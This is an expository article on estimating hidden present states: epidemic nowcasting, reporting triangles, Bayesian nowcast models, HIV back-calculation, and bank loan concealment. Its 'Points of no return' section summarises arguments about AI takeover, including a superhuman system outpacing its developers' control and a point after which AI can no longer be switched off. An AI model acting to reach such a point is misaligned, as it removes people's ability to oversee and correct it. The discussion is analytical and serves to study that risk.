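# Epidemic nowcasting and bank stress testing as methods for estimating a hidden present state

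## What is a hidden present state, and why do indicators report it late?

Epidemic nowcasting and bank stress testing are ways to learn about a condition that routine figures do not yet show. A nowcast is an estimate of the present or very recent past from incomplete data. Epidemiologists use nowcasts to estimate how many people are falling ill this week, before most of the week's reports arrive. A stress test projects how an institution would fare under a specified adverse scenario, such as a deep recession. Bank supervisors use stress tests to judge whether a bank could absorb the losses.

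A nowcast fills in data that have not yet arrived, while an accountant or investor values something a bank already holds. A stress test projects losses that may never happen, so its result does not in itself measure the bank's condition today. In AI, measures of what systems can do, the harm they have caused and how far society depends on them also arrive late. The same basic ideas apply in every case, and a single infection and a single loan are enough to introduce them.

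### One infection and one bad loan

Suppose that a woman catches influenza on 1 March. She feels ill on the 3rd and sees a doctor on the 6th, and a laboratory enters her positive test in the national database on the 9th. From 1 March she is part of the hidden state: the true present condition of a system, which nobody can observe directly and which epidemiologists have to infer. The daily count of confirmed cases is an indicator, a measurable quantity that depends on the hidden state, often with delay and error. The event date of her infection is 1 March and its report date is 9 March, which makes the reporting delay eight days. (Doctors seldom know the day of infection, so in practice the event is often the first day of symptoms.)

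Suppose a bank has lent against an office building, and the main tenant moves out in January. The rent no longer covers the interest, but the owner pays the difference from savings until August, then misses a payment. The bank records a loss the following March. The hidden state is what the loan is really worth, and the missed payment and the recorded loss are indicators of it. The event date is harder to fix than in the woman's case, because a loan usually goes bad gradually. Choosing the tenant's departure as the event, rather than the first missed payment, makes the measured delay seven months longer.

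Late reports also change figures after they are published. The health ministry's count of people who fell ill in the first week of March leaves the woman out if it is published on the 8th but includes her by the 15th. Each version is a vintage, a data series as it stood on a given day. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) tracked counts of influenza-like illness in several Latin American countries against the final counts after weeks of corrections. Figures settled faster in some countries than in others, so fresh counts from different countries are not comparable.

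The choice between event and report dates can change the apparent course of an epidemic. *The epidemiological characteristics of deaths with COVID-19* (Bai, Shi and colleagues, 2020) plots three curves for the same 1,833 people, all of whom had died in Wuhan by 24 February 2020. Their first symptoms peaked on 23 January, their diagnoses on 1 February and their deaths on 14 February. Anyone tracking only deaths would have seen a peak 22 days after new illness in this group had peaked.

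### Four sources of lateness

Part of the delay comes from the process itself. An infected person has no symptoms during the incubation period, which *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) put at 4.84 days on average for early cases. Similarly, the owner's savings cover the loan payments for seven months, so there is no missed payment to record during that time.

Administrative steps add further delay, because a patient has to reach a clinic, a doctor has to recognise the disease and order the test, and a clerk has to file the result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiological characteristics and transmission dynamics of the early stage Chikungunya fever outbreak*, studied an outbreak of this mosquito-borne disease in the Chinese city of Foshan. Hospitals there must report a case within 24 hours of diagnosis, yet 22 days passed between the first probable patient's symptoms and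 the report. Infections were doubling every 3.5 days, a pace at which they would grow nearly 80-fold in 22 days. Effort can shorten this kind of delay. Once the authorities knew of the outbreak and hospitals had begun testing, the median time from symptoms to report fell from four days to one.

Indicators can also miss things because of the rules on when something counts, and faster clerical work would not change this. The Foshan figures include only patients with a positive laboratory test, so they leave out anyone who has the typical fever and joint pain but was not tested. Similarly, the office loan does not count towards a bank's delinquency rate, the share of its loans with overdue payments, as long as the owner keeps paying.

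The remaining source is concealment. Memon and colleagues cite a national study in Kenya in which 12% of people admitted to not wearing masks, while direct observation found that the true figure was near 90%. In their simulations, such false reports led the health authority to overestimate compliance and respond too weakly, so the epidemic took longer to control. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the errors were all in the same direction.

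The evidence of concealment by banks is disputed. Crosignani and Prazad (2024), in *Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market*, examined loan-level supervisory data on commercial real estate (CRE) and concluded that banks had extended the terms of impaired mortgages to avoid writing off capital. They estimated that this crowded out new lending, reducing new CRE mortgage lending by about 5% from early 2022. In May 2026, David Glancy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, reached the opposite conclusion about large banks. According to The Real Deal's *extend and pretend does not exist economist says* (2026), Glancy found that banks had extended about half of maturing loans by volume since 2023, compared with a percentage in the mid-40s before the pandemic and 60% early in it.

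A normal extension rate makes it less likely that banks are hiding bad loans on a large scale, though a bank could extend the wrong loans without changing its total. CRE Daily's *Fed Paper Challenges “Extend And Pretend” CRE Narrative* reports Glancy's evidence that lenders became less willing after 2022 to extend low-yielding loans and loans on which they can claim only the property, which looks more like caution than concealment. Small banks' delinquencies stayed low through 2023, but an outsider could not tell from that alone whether their loans were sound. Glancy and Kurtzman noted that such figures might mask strain if the banks were keeping bad loans alive.

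### What delay costs while the hidden state grows

A reporting delay would do little harm if the hidden state were constant, because its past and present values would be the same. When the state is growing, today's reports give an earlier, smaller value, and a short calculation gives the difference between that value and the current one.

Let i(t) be the number of new infections per day at time t, growing at a constant rate r, so that infections u days ago numbered i(t) × exp(−ru). Let f(u) be the density of delays: the share of infections that enter the data u days after they occur. Assume for now that every infection enters the data eventually. Today's reports, y(t), are then the sum over all past days of that day's infections times the share with exactly the right delay:

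y(t) = ∫ i(t − u) f(u) du = i(t) × ∫ exp(−ru) f(u) du = i(t) × E[exp(−rD)]

Here D is the delay of a randomly chosen infection and E is the average over all infections, so reports equal the current true level times the average of exp(−r × delay). Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, derive the same factor for cumulative totals. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, call it the "factor of underestimation" and note that it stays constant while growth is exponential.

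If infections double every 7 days, their growth rate r is ln 2 / 7, or about 0.099 per day. If every report takes exactly 14 days, infections double twice before a report arrives, so reports show 25% of the true level. Real delays vary, and statisticians often describe them with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with mean m and shape parameter k. Reports then show a fraction (1 + rm/k)^(−k) of the true level. With the same mean of 14 days and a shape parameter of 2, this is (1 + 0.693)^(−2), or about 35%.

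| Doubling time | Reports as a share of the true level, every delay 14 days | The same, gamma delays with mean 14 days and shape 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 71% | 73% |
| 14 days | 50% | 55% |
| 7 days | 25% | 35% |
| 3.5 days | 6% | 18% |

When infections are rising, variation in the delay brings the number of daily reports closer to the current number of new infections, because the quick reports come from the most recent days, when infections were most numerous. When infections are falling, reports are too high. If infections halve every 7 days, a fixed 14-day delay makes reports four times the current number of new infections.

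When an epidemic is growing quickly, the incubation period alone can keep the daily number of new symptomatic cases far below the number of new infections. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* assumed growth of 0.25 per day in the early epidemic, a doubling time of under three days. With that growth and the paper's gamma-distributed incubation period, the number of people developing symptoms each day would be about 36% of the number catching the virus, even before any delay from testing.

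Late reports also delay the response. If an epidemic is growing at rate r and the authorities act Δ days late, the epidemic they face is larger by a factor of exp(rΔ). Although this factor is the same whenever the delay occurs, *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) shows that the burden a fixed delay adds grows exponentially with the date of the intervention, at the same rate as the epidemic. If infections double every week, a week's delay adds 100 infections a day when there are 100 a day, and 10,000 when there are 10,000.

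### When extrapolation repairs the level, and when it fails

The formula also gives a way to correct for the delay. If r and the delay distribution are constant, the factor E[exp(−rD)] is a fixed number, and reports grow at exactly the same rate as the infections behind them. *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (Valaška and Boďová, 2026) proves this for both fixed and random delays. On a logarithmic chart, the two series are parallel lines. An analyst can read the growth rate from the reports, look up the delay distribution, and divide the reported level by the resulting factor. In the example with a fixed delay, this means multiplying the reported level by four.

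Britton and Scalia Tomba tried this on 1,000 simulated outbreaks with parameters close to those of the West African Ebola epidemic. When 4,500 patients had been reported, they made up 70% of everyone infected so far on average, and between 68% and 72% in nearly every run, as the formula predicts. About 1,900 more people had been infected but not yet counted. The simulations were built with constant growth and known delays, so the result shows how well the method works when its assumptions hold.

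Nishiura and colleagues applied the correction to the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong, where the late events were deaths. Using data up to 27 March, they estimated that 18.1% of confirmed patients would die (confidence interval 10.5% to 28.1%). The final figure was 17.2%. Estimates from the first days of the outbreak had been too high.

Extrapolation corrects only for delay. If half of infections consistently go unreported, reported cases still grow at the same rate as infections, so the missing half can't be detected from the reports alone. *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections* estimated infections from deaths, assuming a fixed doubling time, and found that reported cases early in the COVID-19 pandemic were one or two orders of magnitude lower. Delay alone can't easily explain a gap that large.

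Scaling up reports to correct for the delay fails when the growth rate changes. If reports lag infections by a fixed d days, today's reports show the growth rate of d days ago. Suppose the lag is two weeks and infections have been doubling weekly, so that infections stand at 100 a day and reports at 25. If growth then stops, reports keep doubling weekly for two more weeks and reach 100 a day. An analyst who still multiplies reports by four would estimate 400 infections a day, when the true figure is 100. If infections had instead begun to double every 3.5 days, the analyst would still estimate 400, but the true figure would be 1,600.

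Valaška and Boďová modelled two virus variants competing for a shrinking pool of susceptible people, with a different delay for each variant. Because the delays differed, the comparison set one variant's growth on one date against the other's growth on another date. The estimated advantage of the newer variant could therefore be substantially wrong even though the data lay close to a straight line on the chart.

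A change in the delay distorts reports in a similar way. Suppose every case has the same delay. If that delay shortens by a tenth of a day every day, reports grow 10% faster than infections. If it lengthens by half a day every day, as it might in an overwhelmed laboratory, reports grow at half the true rate. In Foshan, reports peaked on 19 July, two days before new symptoms did. This could not have happened under a constant delay, and it probably happened because expanded testing cleared a backlog of patients who had fallen ill earlier.

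Analysts also have to estimate the delay from the same incomplete data. Patients with long delays are missing from recent data (right truncation), and *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) reports that ignoring this in a fast-growing epidemic can understate the mean delay by up to 50%. An analyst who mistook the 14-day delay for 7 days would double the reports instead of quadrupling them. According to the same paper, current methods also do not fully handle delays that change over time. Both problems affect the data on the Wuhan deaths, where the median time from symptoms to diagnosis fell from 15 days for people who fell ill before 15 January to 5 days for those who fell ill after the end of the month. Diagnosis probably did speed up, but people in the later group had at most 24 days to fall ill, receive a diagnosis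 and die before the data closed, so the slow cases were left out.

### Points of no return

One argument about AI suggests that these delays also matter because the chance to act may pass before an indicator moves. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should plan around the last date on which they can still significantly reduce it, rather than the day on which AI systems visibly hold power. That last date may come years before familiar milestones such as a doubling of world output in four years.

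Kokotajlo gave three examples. A developer might have a superhuman system under control in the laboratory but no idea how to make it safe, while competitors are about to build and release their own. Narrow AI systems might become so profitable throughout the economy that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that no government takes the risk seriously. In each case, the usual indicators could look normal on the day the opportunity closed. Kokotajlo added that influence might decline over several years, and that the decline might already have begun.

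A critic replying to the post objected that a point of no return is not a fact about the world in the way that a takeover would be. For example, when it becomes too late to stop a dropped one-kilogram ball depends on the net used to catch it. If the net can stop the ball at up to 19.6 metres per second, the point comes after two seconds, and if it can stop the ball at twice that speed, the point comes after four. The critic also doubted that something as complex as influence over the future would have a single identifiable point of no return. Kokotajlo accepted that the point is relative to a particular group and its present influence, and considered this compatible with the original post.

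The same difficulty came up over a later essay, *AI timelines and points of no return*. The essay defines a "soft" point of no return as the point when people could still switch AI systems off in theory but too little political will remains to do it. One reply observed that political will comes and goes, so its absence today does not rule out its return. The author answered that the term referred to a state in which no independent will to govern was left at all. That definition is coherent, but people living through such a state would find it very hard to distinguish from a temporary lack of will.

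The objection rules out a single date that holds for everybody, but not the narrower claim that each intervention has a last useful day and that a late indicator makes that day easy to miss. Suppose a city's contact tracers can handle at most 1,000 new infections a day, infections double weekly, and every report takes 14 days. Tracing stops being feasible when reports reach 250 a day. If the city needs a week to hire the tracers, it has to decide when reports reach 125 a day. If it can hire twice as many, it gains another week. To do the same calculation for AI, someone would have to name the intervention, find the level at which it stops working, and estimate how far the available indicator lags.

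## How do epidemiologists count cases that have not been reported yet?

Scaling up a whole series of case counts by a single factor works only while the epidemic grows at a constant rate. Health agencies can often do better, because many of their records include both the day a patient fell ill, gave a sample or entered hospital and the day the report arrived. Epidemiologists can use these dates to estimate what share of each day's cases should have been reported by now, and correct each day's count separately. This method works whether cases are rising, falling or levelling off, as long as reporting delays stay stable.

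### The reporting triangle

The most recent case counts in an epidemic curve are too low because some reports have not arrived yet, a problem called right truncation. Someone who fell ill yesterday appears in today's data only if their report arrived within a day, so recent days are missing more cases than earlier ones. The number of days affected depends on how quickly reports arrive. Laboratories in England report most cases of norovirus, a common stomach infection, within a week. Genetic sequences of the COVID-19 virus tend to arrive weeks after the sample is taken. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes an American project that therefore collects estimates of each variant's share for the previous 31 days as well as the next 10.

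Suppose a city's laboratories report 50% of cases on the day people fall ill, 30% a day later and 20% two days later. On Wednesday evening, the reports received so far form a table called a reporting triangle, with a row for each date of illness and a column for each delay. The empty cells are for reports that have not arrived yet.

| Day of illness | Same day | One day later | Two days later | Reported so far | Share expected by now | Estimated final count |
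|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Tuesday | 55 | 33 | | 88 | 80% | 110 |
| Wednesday | 60 | | | 60 | 50% | 120 |

Dividing the raw totals of 100, 88 and 60 by the share of each day's cases that should have arrived gives 100, 110 and 120, so the estimated counts rise even though the raw totals fall steeply. In symbols, the estimated final count for day t is C(t) / F(T − t), where C(t) is the number of cases from day t reported so far, T is today and F(u) is the share of cases that arrive within u days.

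Analysts usually have to estimate the shares from the same triangle, and simply tallying the delays gives the wrong answer. Of the 248 reports received by Wednesday evening, 165 arrived on the same day. That is 67%, when the true share is 50%, because the slower reports for Tuesday and Wednesday have not arrived yet. An analyst who used the tallied shares would get corrected counts of 100, 96 and 90, which still show a fall.

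The chain-ladder method avoids the error by comparing columns only over the rows where both are complete. For Monday and Tuesday together, 105 reports came on the same day and 63 a day later, so the total after one day is 1.6 times the same-day count. For Monday, 80 reports had come by the next day and another 20 followed, so the final count is 1.25 times the count after one day. The final count is then 1.6 × 1.25 = 2 times the same-day count, which gives the correct same-day share of 50%. The method comes from insurance. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025) explain in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* that an insurer must set money aside for claims "incurred but not reported", where the accident has happened but the claim has not yet arrived.

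Division fails when no reports have arrived, because zero divided by any share is zero. The software package baselinenowcast, designed for public health agencies, replaces C/F with (C + 1 − F)/F. This raises Wednesday's estimate only from 120 to 121, but it would give an estimate of 1 if no reports had arrived.

Chance also matters more when counts are small. If 120 people fall ill and each has an even chance of being reported the same day, doubling the same-day count will typically miss the true total by about 11, or 9%. If 12 people fall ill, the typical miss is between 3 and 4, or 29%. Real reporting is more erratic than this, so baselinenowcast uses the size of its past errors to set the width of the range around today's estimate. To measure those errors, it rebuilds the triangle as it stood on earlier days, repeats the nowcast for each, and compares the results with later reports.

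### Modelling the whole triangle

Bayesian models describe the entire triangle with probabilities. They start from a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and update it with the cells already filled. They produce a range of possible final counts with a probability for each.

Let N(t) be the final count for day t, n(t, d) the number of those cases that arrive after d days, and p(d) the probability of a delay of d days, up to a maximum D. The usual assumption is a multinomial distribution:

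n(t, 0), …, n(t, D) given N(t) ~ Multinomial(N(t); p(0), …, p(D))

Each case falls independently into delay column d with probability p(d). For a recent day t, only the columns up to T − t are visible, so the probability that a visible case has delay d is p(d) / F(T − t), where F(T − t) is the total probability of the visible columns. Dividing by F(T − t) corrects for right truncation. If N(t) follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ(t), each cell follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ(t) × p(d), and the filled cells provide information about both the epidemic and the delays.

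*Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, by Höhle and an der Heiden, builds such a model for an outbreak of dangerous *E. coli* spread by sprouts. It nowcasts daily hospital admissions for haemolytic-uraemic syndrome, a severe complication that affected 855 people. On 23 May, early in the outbreak, the authorities asked local health offices to pass on suspected cases without the usual quality checks, and delays dropped. The fullest version of the model therefore lets the delay distribution change on that date. It also assumes that λ(t) follows a smooth curve.

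McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, introduced a simpler form of smoothing. Their model, NobBS, treats the logarithm of λ as a random walk:

log λ(t) = log λ(t − 1) + a random step

The model estimates the typical size of the steps from the data. Because infections cause further infections, last week's level helps estimate this week's, but the chain-ladder method does not use that information.

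Suppose last week's count was 100, weekly changes are typically about 10%, and only 5% of cases are reported in the week people fall ill. If 10 reports arrive this week, dividing by 5% gives an estimate of 200 cases. But chance could easily produce 10 reports instead of the expected 5, whereas a doubling of cases within a week would be extraordinary. The most probable level under the random walk is therefore about 105. If all the counts were a hundred times larger, chance could not explain 1,000 reports instead of 500, and the estimate would be about 18,700, close to the 20,000 from division. Smoothing matters most when reports are few, but it makes the estimate worse when a sudden change is real. If cases had in fact doubled to 200, the estimate of 105 would be little more than half the true figure.

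The chain-ladder method estimates the delays and then treats them as known, so any error in them passes into the counts. Joint estimation widens the range for the counts to reflect uncertainty about the delays. The software package epinowcast extends this approach to more complicated reporting patterns. According to epinowcast's *Model definition and implementation*, the default model combines a random walk with a delay curve, and users can add effects on the "reporting hazard", the probability that a case not reported earlier is reported after exactly d days. In the city above, the hazard is 50% on the day of illness and 60% a day later, when 30 of the remaining 50 cases are reported.

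The hazard is useful because some disruptions depend on the date of the report. A public holiday delays every case still waiting to be reported that day, whether the patient fell ill the day before or the week before. These cases lie along a diagonal of the reporting triangle, and a model with one number per row and one per column cannot represent a disruption along a diagonal.

### Tests against the final count

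Once the late reports are in, researchers can check how close each nowcast's central estimate was to the final count, and how often the prediction intervals contained that count. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time.

Höhle and an der Heiden scored 330 nowcasts made over 33 days, each for admissions between 3 and 12 days earlier. The version with smoothing and changing delays had the lowest error, about a fifth below that of a simpler version that corrected for truncation but assumed constant delays. However, its 95% intervals missed the final figure 9% of the time, against 5% for the simpler version. A version that ignored truncation did almost as well as the simpler one. It gave too much weight to short delays just when the real delays were becoming shorter, so the two errors partly cancelled. In simulated data with constant delays, correcting for truncation was better throughout.

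McGough and colleagues tested NobBS on 989 weeks of dengue in Puerto Rico and 170 weeks of influenza-like illness in the United States. About 4% of dengue cases entered the data in the week people fell ill, compared with 82% of influenza-like illness cases. The 95% intervals contained the final count in 87% of dengue weeks and 100% of influenza weeks, so they were somewhat too narrow for dengue and too wide for influenza. For dengue, the central estimate was off by an average of 16 cases a week, in weeks that averaged 48 cases.

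The NobBS paper also tested Höhle and an der Heiden's software on the same data. The software produced no dengue nowcast in the 45% of weeks that began with no reports, whereas NobBS could estimate cases in those weeks because of its random walk. On influenza, the software's central estimates were slightly more accurate than those of NobBS, but its 95% intervals were so narrow that they never contained the final count. The comparison did not use the fullest version of Höhle and an der Heiden's model, because the software offered a smooth epidemic curve only together with preset dates for changes in the reporting delay, and the data suggested no such dates.

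Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) tested nowcasts in real time in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*. They registered their scoring rules in advance, then collected daily nowcasts from eight independently run models between 22 November 2021 and 29 April 2022. Each nowcast covered the current day and the previous 28. The models estimated the number of people in hospital with COVID-19 per 100,000 inhabitants, grouped by the week in which a health office registered their positive test. Some of the people missing from the count had not yet entered hospital, so these nowcasts were partly forecasts.

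The correction mattered for policy because Germany tied restrictions to thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 and applied them to the first published figure. Nationally, that figure included only 50% to 60% of the eventual total. The share was over 75% in Bremen but under 50% in Saxony, so a first figure of 3 meant a final figure below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony.

Most of the models cut the error of the uncorrected figures by about 80%, measured by a score that penalises both wide intervals and missed outcomes. The best, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, cut it by about 90% nationally. Nearly all the intervals were too narrow, especially for the oldest dates, where some models' intervals contained very few of the final figures. Most teams had assumed that no report would take longer than about 40 days, but after 70 days the figures still had more than 3% to rise. So as the other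 reports came in, the intervals narrowed around a figure that was slightly too low.

The Ilmenau model and a simpler model from Karlsruhe both based their intervals on past errors, and theirs were the most realistic. The Ilmenau model allowed for delays of up to 84 days. When the Karlsruhe team later doubled its model's maximum delay to 80 days, the model's score and coverage improved. For the latest week, which matters most to decision-makers, an average of all the models did best.

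baselinenowcast is a generalised version of the Karlsruhe model. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, found and fixed an error in the original code, then tested the new package on the same German data. Its 50% intervals contained the final figure 55% of the time and its 95% intervals 96% of the time. This was an easier test than the original, because "final" now meant whatever arrived within 40 days, and the very late reports that had hurt the earlier models no longer counted.

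Baselinenowcast was also tested on norovirus in England, with nowcasts made each Sunday from November 2023 to March 2024 for the latest eight days. Its 90% intervals contained 90% of final counts, but its 50% intervals were too wide, containing well over half. Repeating the previous week's figures gave more than twice baselinenowcast's error. Two more elaborate models had lower error than baselinenowcast, by 11% for epinowcast and by 35% for a model with smooth curves for both date and delay.

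| Test | Stated coverage | Share of final counts inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Höhle and an der Heiden, hospital admissions, changing delays | 95% | 91% |
| McGough and colleagues, NobBS, dengue | 95% | 87% |
| McGough and colleagues, NobBS, influenza-like illness | 95% | 100% |
| Johnson and colleagues, baselinenowcast, COVID-19 in hospital | 95% | 96% |
| Johnson and colleagues, baselinenowcast, norovirus | 90% | 90% |
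| Johnson and colleagues, epinowcast, norovirus | 90% | 88% |

Prediction intervals that work well for single days can still work poorly for weekly totals. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *An application of nowcasting methods*, had earlier tested the model with smooth curves on the norovirus data. The model's 90% intervals contained 89% of daily counts but only 78% of weekly totals, probably because errors on neighbouring days tend to go in the same direction.

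### Surges, small counts and deletions

Every correction uses past delays to interpret today's reports. Suppose the city's laboratories are overwhelmed on Wednesday and report only 36 of that day's 120 cases (30%) on the same day. Dividing by the usual 50% would give 72, so the corrected figures would show cases falling from 110 to 72 when they had risen to 120.

In Saxony in November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals fell behind with their reports, and most of the German nowcasts came out too low. Wolffram and colleagues put a warning on their website about the problem, which no model could have detected from the numbers alone. The Easter weekend of 2022 had a similar effect, and nowcasts on the following Tuesday were much too low. A day later, one model produced an extremely wide interval for Lower Saxony because the delays had shifted, which distorted the average of the models but not their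 median.

Partial reports are usually worth using, even though they occasionally mislead. In the week ending 14 January 2024, unusually few norovirus reports arrived on time, and the models that scaled them up gave estimates that were too low. Mellor and colleagues had also run a model that discarded the latest week's reports and forecast that week from older data, so the delay did not affect it. Over the whole winter, however, that model's average daily error was 7.2 cases, compared with 3.4 for the model with smooth curves and 4.1 for epinowcast.

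Another way to handle changing delays is to estimate them from recent data only, but a short window contains fewer observations. *Evaluation of Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking* (Greene, McGough and colleagues, 2020) reports better results from a two-week window than from a three-week one in New York City in spring 2020. For dengue, McGough and colleagues found that a five-week window gave relative errors more than ten times as large as those from windows of 12 weeks or longer. The five-week window followed the changing delays more closely, but its estimates of the typical weekly change in cases fluctuated widely.

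Small counts caused the most dramatic errors in the dengue data. In one week of August 1998, the number of first-week reports rose by 16, after ten weeks in which it had typically changed by two or three. When only 4% of cases are reported in the first week, 16 extra reports correspond to 400 extra cases. NobBS greatly overestimated the count, despite its smoothing, but its estimate recovered the next week. The same thing happened in August 2010.

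Analysts can use delay estimates from a larger group, but only if cases in both groups are reported at a similar speed. Johnson and colleagues applied national delays to German children under five, the group with the fewest cases. Reports on young children arrived faster than average, so using the national delays overestimated how many cases were still unreported, and the error more than doubled.

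Downward revisions are also a problem for these models, which estimate how many cases are still to be added and so cannot produce a nowcast below the number already reported. On 12 and 13 January 2022, Bremen removed a batch of apparently mistaken hospital records, and every nowcast made just before then turned out too high. Deletions also put negative numbers into the reporting triangle. To keep the calculation working, baselinenowcast spreads these over neighbouring cells, but this does not predict future deletions.

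Adding another indicator can make a nowcast less dependent on stable delays, but it also adds an assumption. The Ilmenau model predicted hospital cases from confirmed infections, assuming that a constant share of infected people would need hospital care. When the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta in January 2022, that share fell and the model's estimates became too high.

### Cases that will never be reported

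A nowcast estimates only the cases that will eventually be reported. In the multinomial model, N(t) is the number of cases that eventually reach the database, and the delay probabilities for those cases add up to 100%. Like simple extrapolation, a nowcast therefore cannot detect if a constant share of infections, even three in four, never enters the data. Estimating infections that are never diagnosed requires other evidence, such as tests of wastewater or of a random sample of the population.

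The tests above have the same limit, because they score each nowcast against the final reported count. A model whose 95% intervals contain that count 95% of the time could still miss three-quarters of infections. A nowcast also does not move cases back to the day of infection, which takes a separate calculation. English norovirus records do not include the day symptoms began, so Mellor and colleagues had to use the sample date for each case. The final count can also include too many people. The German figures included patients who had tested positive but were in hospital mainly for something else, so an accurate nowcast included them too.

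## How are past infections reconstructed from later diagnoses and deaths?

Epidemiologists trace cases back to the day of infection using back-calculation, which uses later events to estimate when the hidden events that caused them occurred. Statisticians developed the method for AIDS, which typically appears about ten years after HIV infection in untreated patients.

### The minimum size of the AIDS epidemic

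In the mid-1980s, American health departments counted AIDS cases, but nobody had representative national data on HIV infections. In 1986 the statisticians Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail showed how to estimate past infections from the number of AIDS diagnoses over time and the distribution of the incubation period between infection and AIDS.

GAO (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives a small example. Suppose doctors diagnose AIDS in 100 people in the first year of an epidemic, and 5% of infected people develop AIDS within a year. Then about 2,000 people must have caught the virus the year before. If 35% develop AIDS within six years, the total will reach 700, so another 600 people will develop it over the next five years.

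This forecast covers only people who already have the virus. Brookmeyer and Gail assumed that nobody caught HIV after 1985, so they called their result of 121,000 AIDS cases by the end of 1991 the "minimum size" of the epidemic. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* (Rothenberg, 1993) gives the number of cases reported by then as 230,941, or 272,510 after adjustment.

The forecast was low partly because of new infections and partly because it assumed a short incubation period. Brookmeyer and Gail had used a median of 4.3 years, based on the studies available in 1986, but later studies pointed to eight to ten years. If AIDS takes longer to develop, each early case implies more infected people who are still well.

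Ireland had recorded 258 AIDS cases by January 1992. In *Minimum size of the AIDS epidemic in Ireland*, Kelly assumed no further infections and repeated the calculation with four different medians.

| Median incubation period | Total cases by end of 1992 | Total cases by end of 1996 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.33 years | 356 | 794 | 930 |
| 8 years | 357 | 919 | 1,850 |
| 10 years | 359 | 955 | 2,540 |
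| 12 years | 360 | 984 | 3,440 |

The estimated size of the epidemic almost quadruples from the top row to the bottom, while the forecast for 1992 barely changes. A longer incubation period means more people are already infected, but a smaller share of them fall ill each year, and over a short forecast the two effects nearly cancel. A good short-term forecast of AIDS cases was therefore weak evidence that the estimate of infections was right. Kelly preferred a median incubation period of eight years and gave a 95% confidence interval of 800 to 2,900 for the eventual total. The interval was calculated as if that median were known, and the estimate for a 12-year median lies outside it.

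### Why small errors grow

The sum that relates late reports to infections applies here too, in weekly steps. If h(j) is the number of infections in week j and f(d) the probability that a diagnosis follows d weeks later, the expected number of diagnoses in week i is:

a(i) = h(1) × f(i − 1) + h(2) × f(i − 2) + … + h(i) × f(0)

Mathematicians call this forward spreading a convolution, and back-calculation reverses it by deconvolution. Deconvolution does not require constant growth, unlike scaling up reports by a single factor.

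Suppose doctors diagnose half of all infections after one week and the other half after two. Infections of 10, 20, 40 and 80 in weeks 1 to 4 then produce 5, 15, 30 and 60 diagnoses in weeks 2 to 5. To work backwards, an analyst doubles the first count to get 10 infections in week 1. Those 10 people also account for 5 of the next 15 diagnoses, so the other 10 are half of week 2's infections, which must number 20. The same steps give 40 for week 3 and 80 for week 4.

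Suppose two extra diagnoses enter the first count by mistake, making it 7. The reconstruction becomes 14, 16, 44 and 76. The estimate for week 1 is 4 too high, so the analyst attributes too many of the next week's diagnoses to week 1 infections and makes the estimate for week 2 4 too low. The error continues to alternate between +4 and −4 every week.

Errors in the estimated infections grow over time when few people are diagnosed early. If a quarter of diagnoses come after one week and three-quarters after two, each error is three times as large as the one before. Two extra diagnoses in the first count then change the estimates for the same infections to 18, −4, 112 and −136, although infections can't be negative. Reconstructing infections from AIDS diagnoses is much harder, because very few people develop AIDS soon after infection.

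### Smoothing and its price

Many different infection curves can produce nearly the same diagnoses, so analysts have to assume which curves are plausible. *When Did HIV Incidence Peak in Harare, Zimbabwe?* describes the difficulty as estimating as many yearly infection figures as there are yearly death counts. It suggests one simple remedy, assuming that infections change only every two years.

A more flexible approach scores each possible curve by how well it explains the diagnoses, then subtracts a penalty for roughness:

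score = log-likelihood of the diagnoses − λ × roughness of the infection curve

A larger λ gives a smoother curve. Brizzi, Birrell and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extending Bayesian back-calculation to estimate age and time specific HIV incidence* that such a penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior that favours smooth curves.

In the weekly example, the strongest form of smoothing assumes that infections grow by the same factor every week. With this assumption, the least-squares fit to the faulty counts of 7, 15, 30 and 60 gives about 10, 20, 40 and 79 infections, very close to the true numbers. The assumption works here because growth was constant.

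For the newest infections, though, a wrong assumption can't be corrected from the data, because nobody infected during week 5 has been diagnosed by the end of that week. The constant-growth curve gives an estimate of about 156 infections for week 5. If people had begun to avoid one another and infections had fallen to 40, the diagnoses so far and the estimate would be the same.

For AIDS, diagnoses revealed little about infections from the most recent years. With Kelly's incubation curve and a ten-year median, only about 0.4% of infected people develop AIDS within one year and under 2% within two. Karon, Dondero and colleagues gave two figures for recent American infections in *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States*, the report of a 1989 workshop. Tests of military personnel implied at least 40,000 a year, while the growth in estimated prevalence implied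 more than 80,000. An extra 40,000 infections would add only about 140 AIDS cases within a year of infection. Doctors were diagnosing more than 40,000 cases a year, and chance alone would typically change that total by about 200, more than the extra infections would.

One analyst's back-calculation for the workshop implied only about 10,000 new infections among adults and adolescents from 1986 through 1988. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) considered this far too low given the military tests, and based its projections on an alternative version with more infections. Estimates of the number of Americans then living with HIV ranged from 650,000 to 1.4 million. CDC settled on about 1 million, partly because blood surveys gave a plausible range of 800,000 to 1.2 million.

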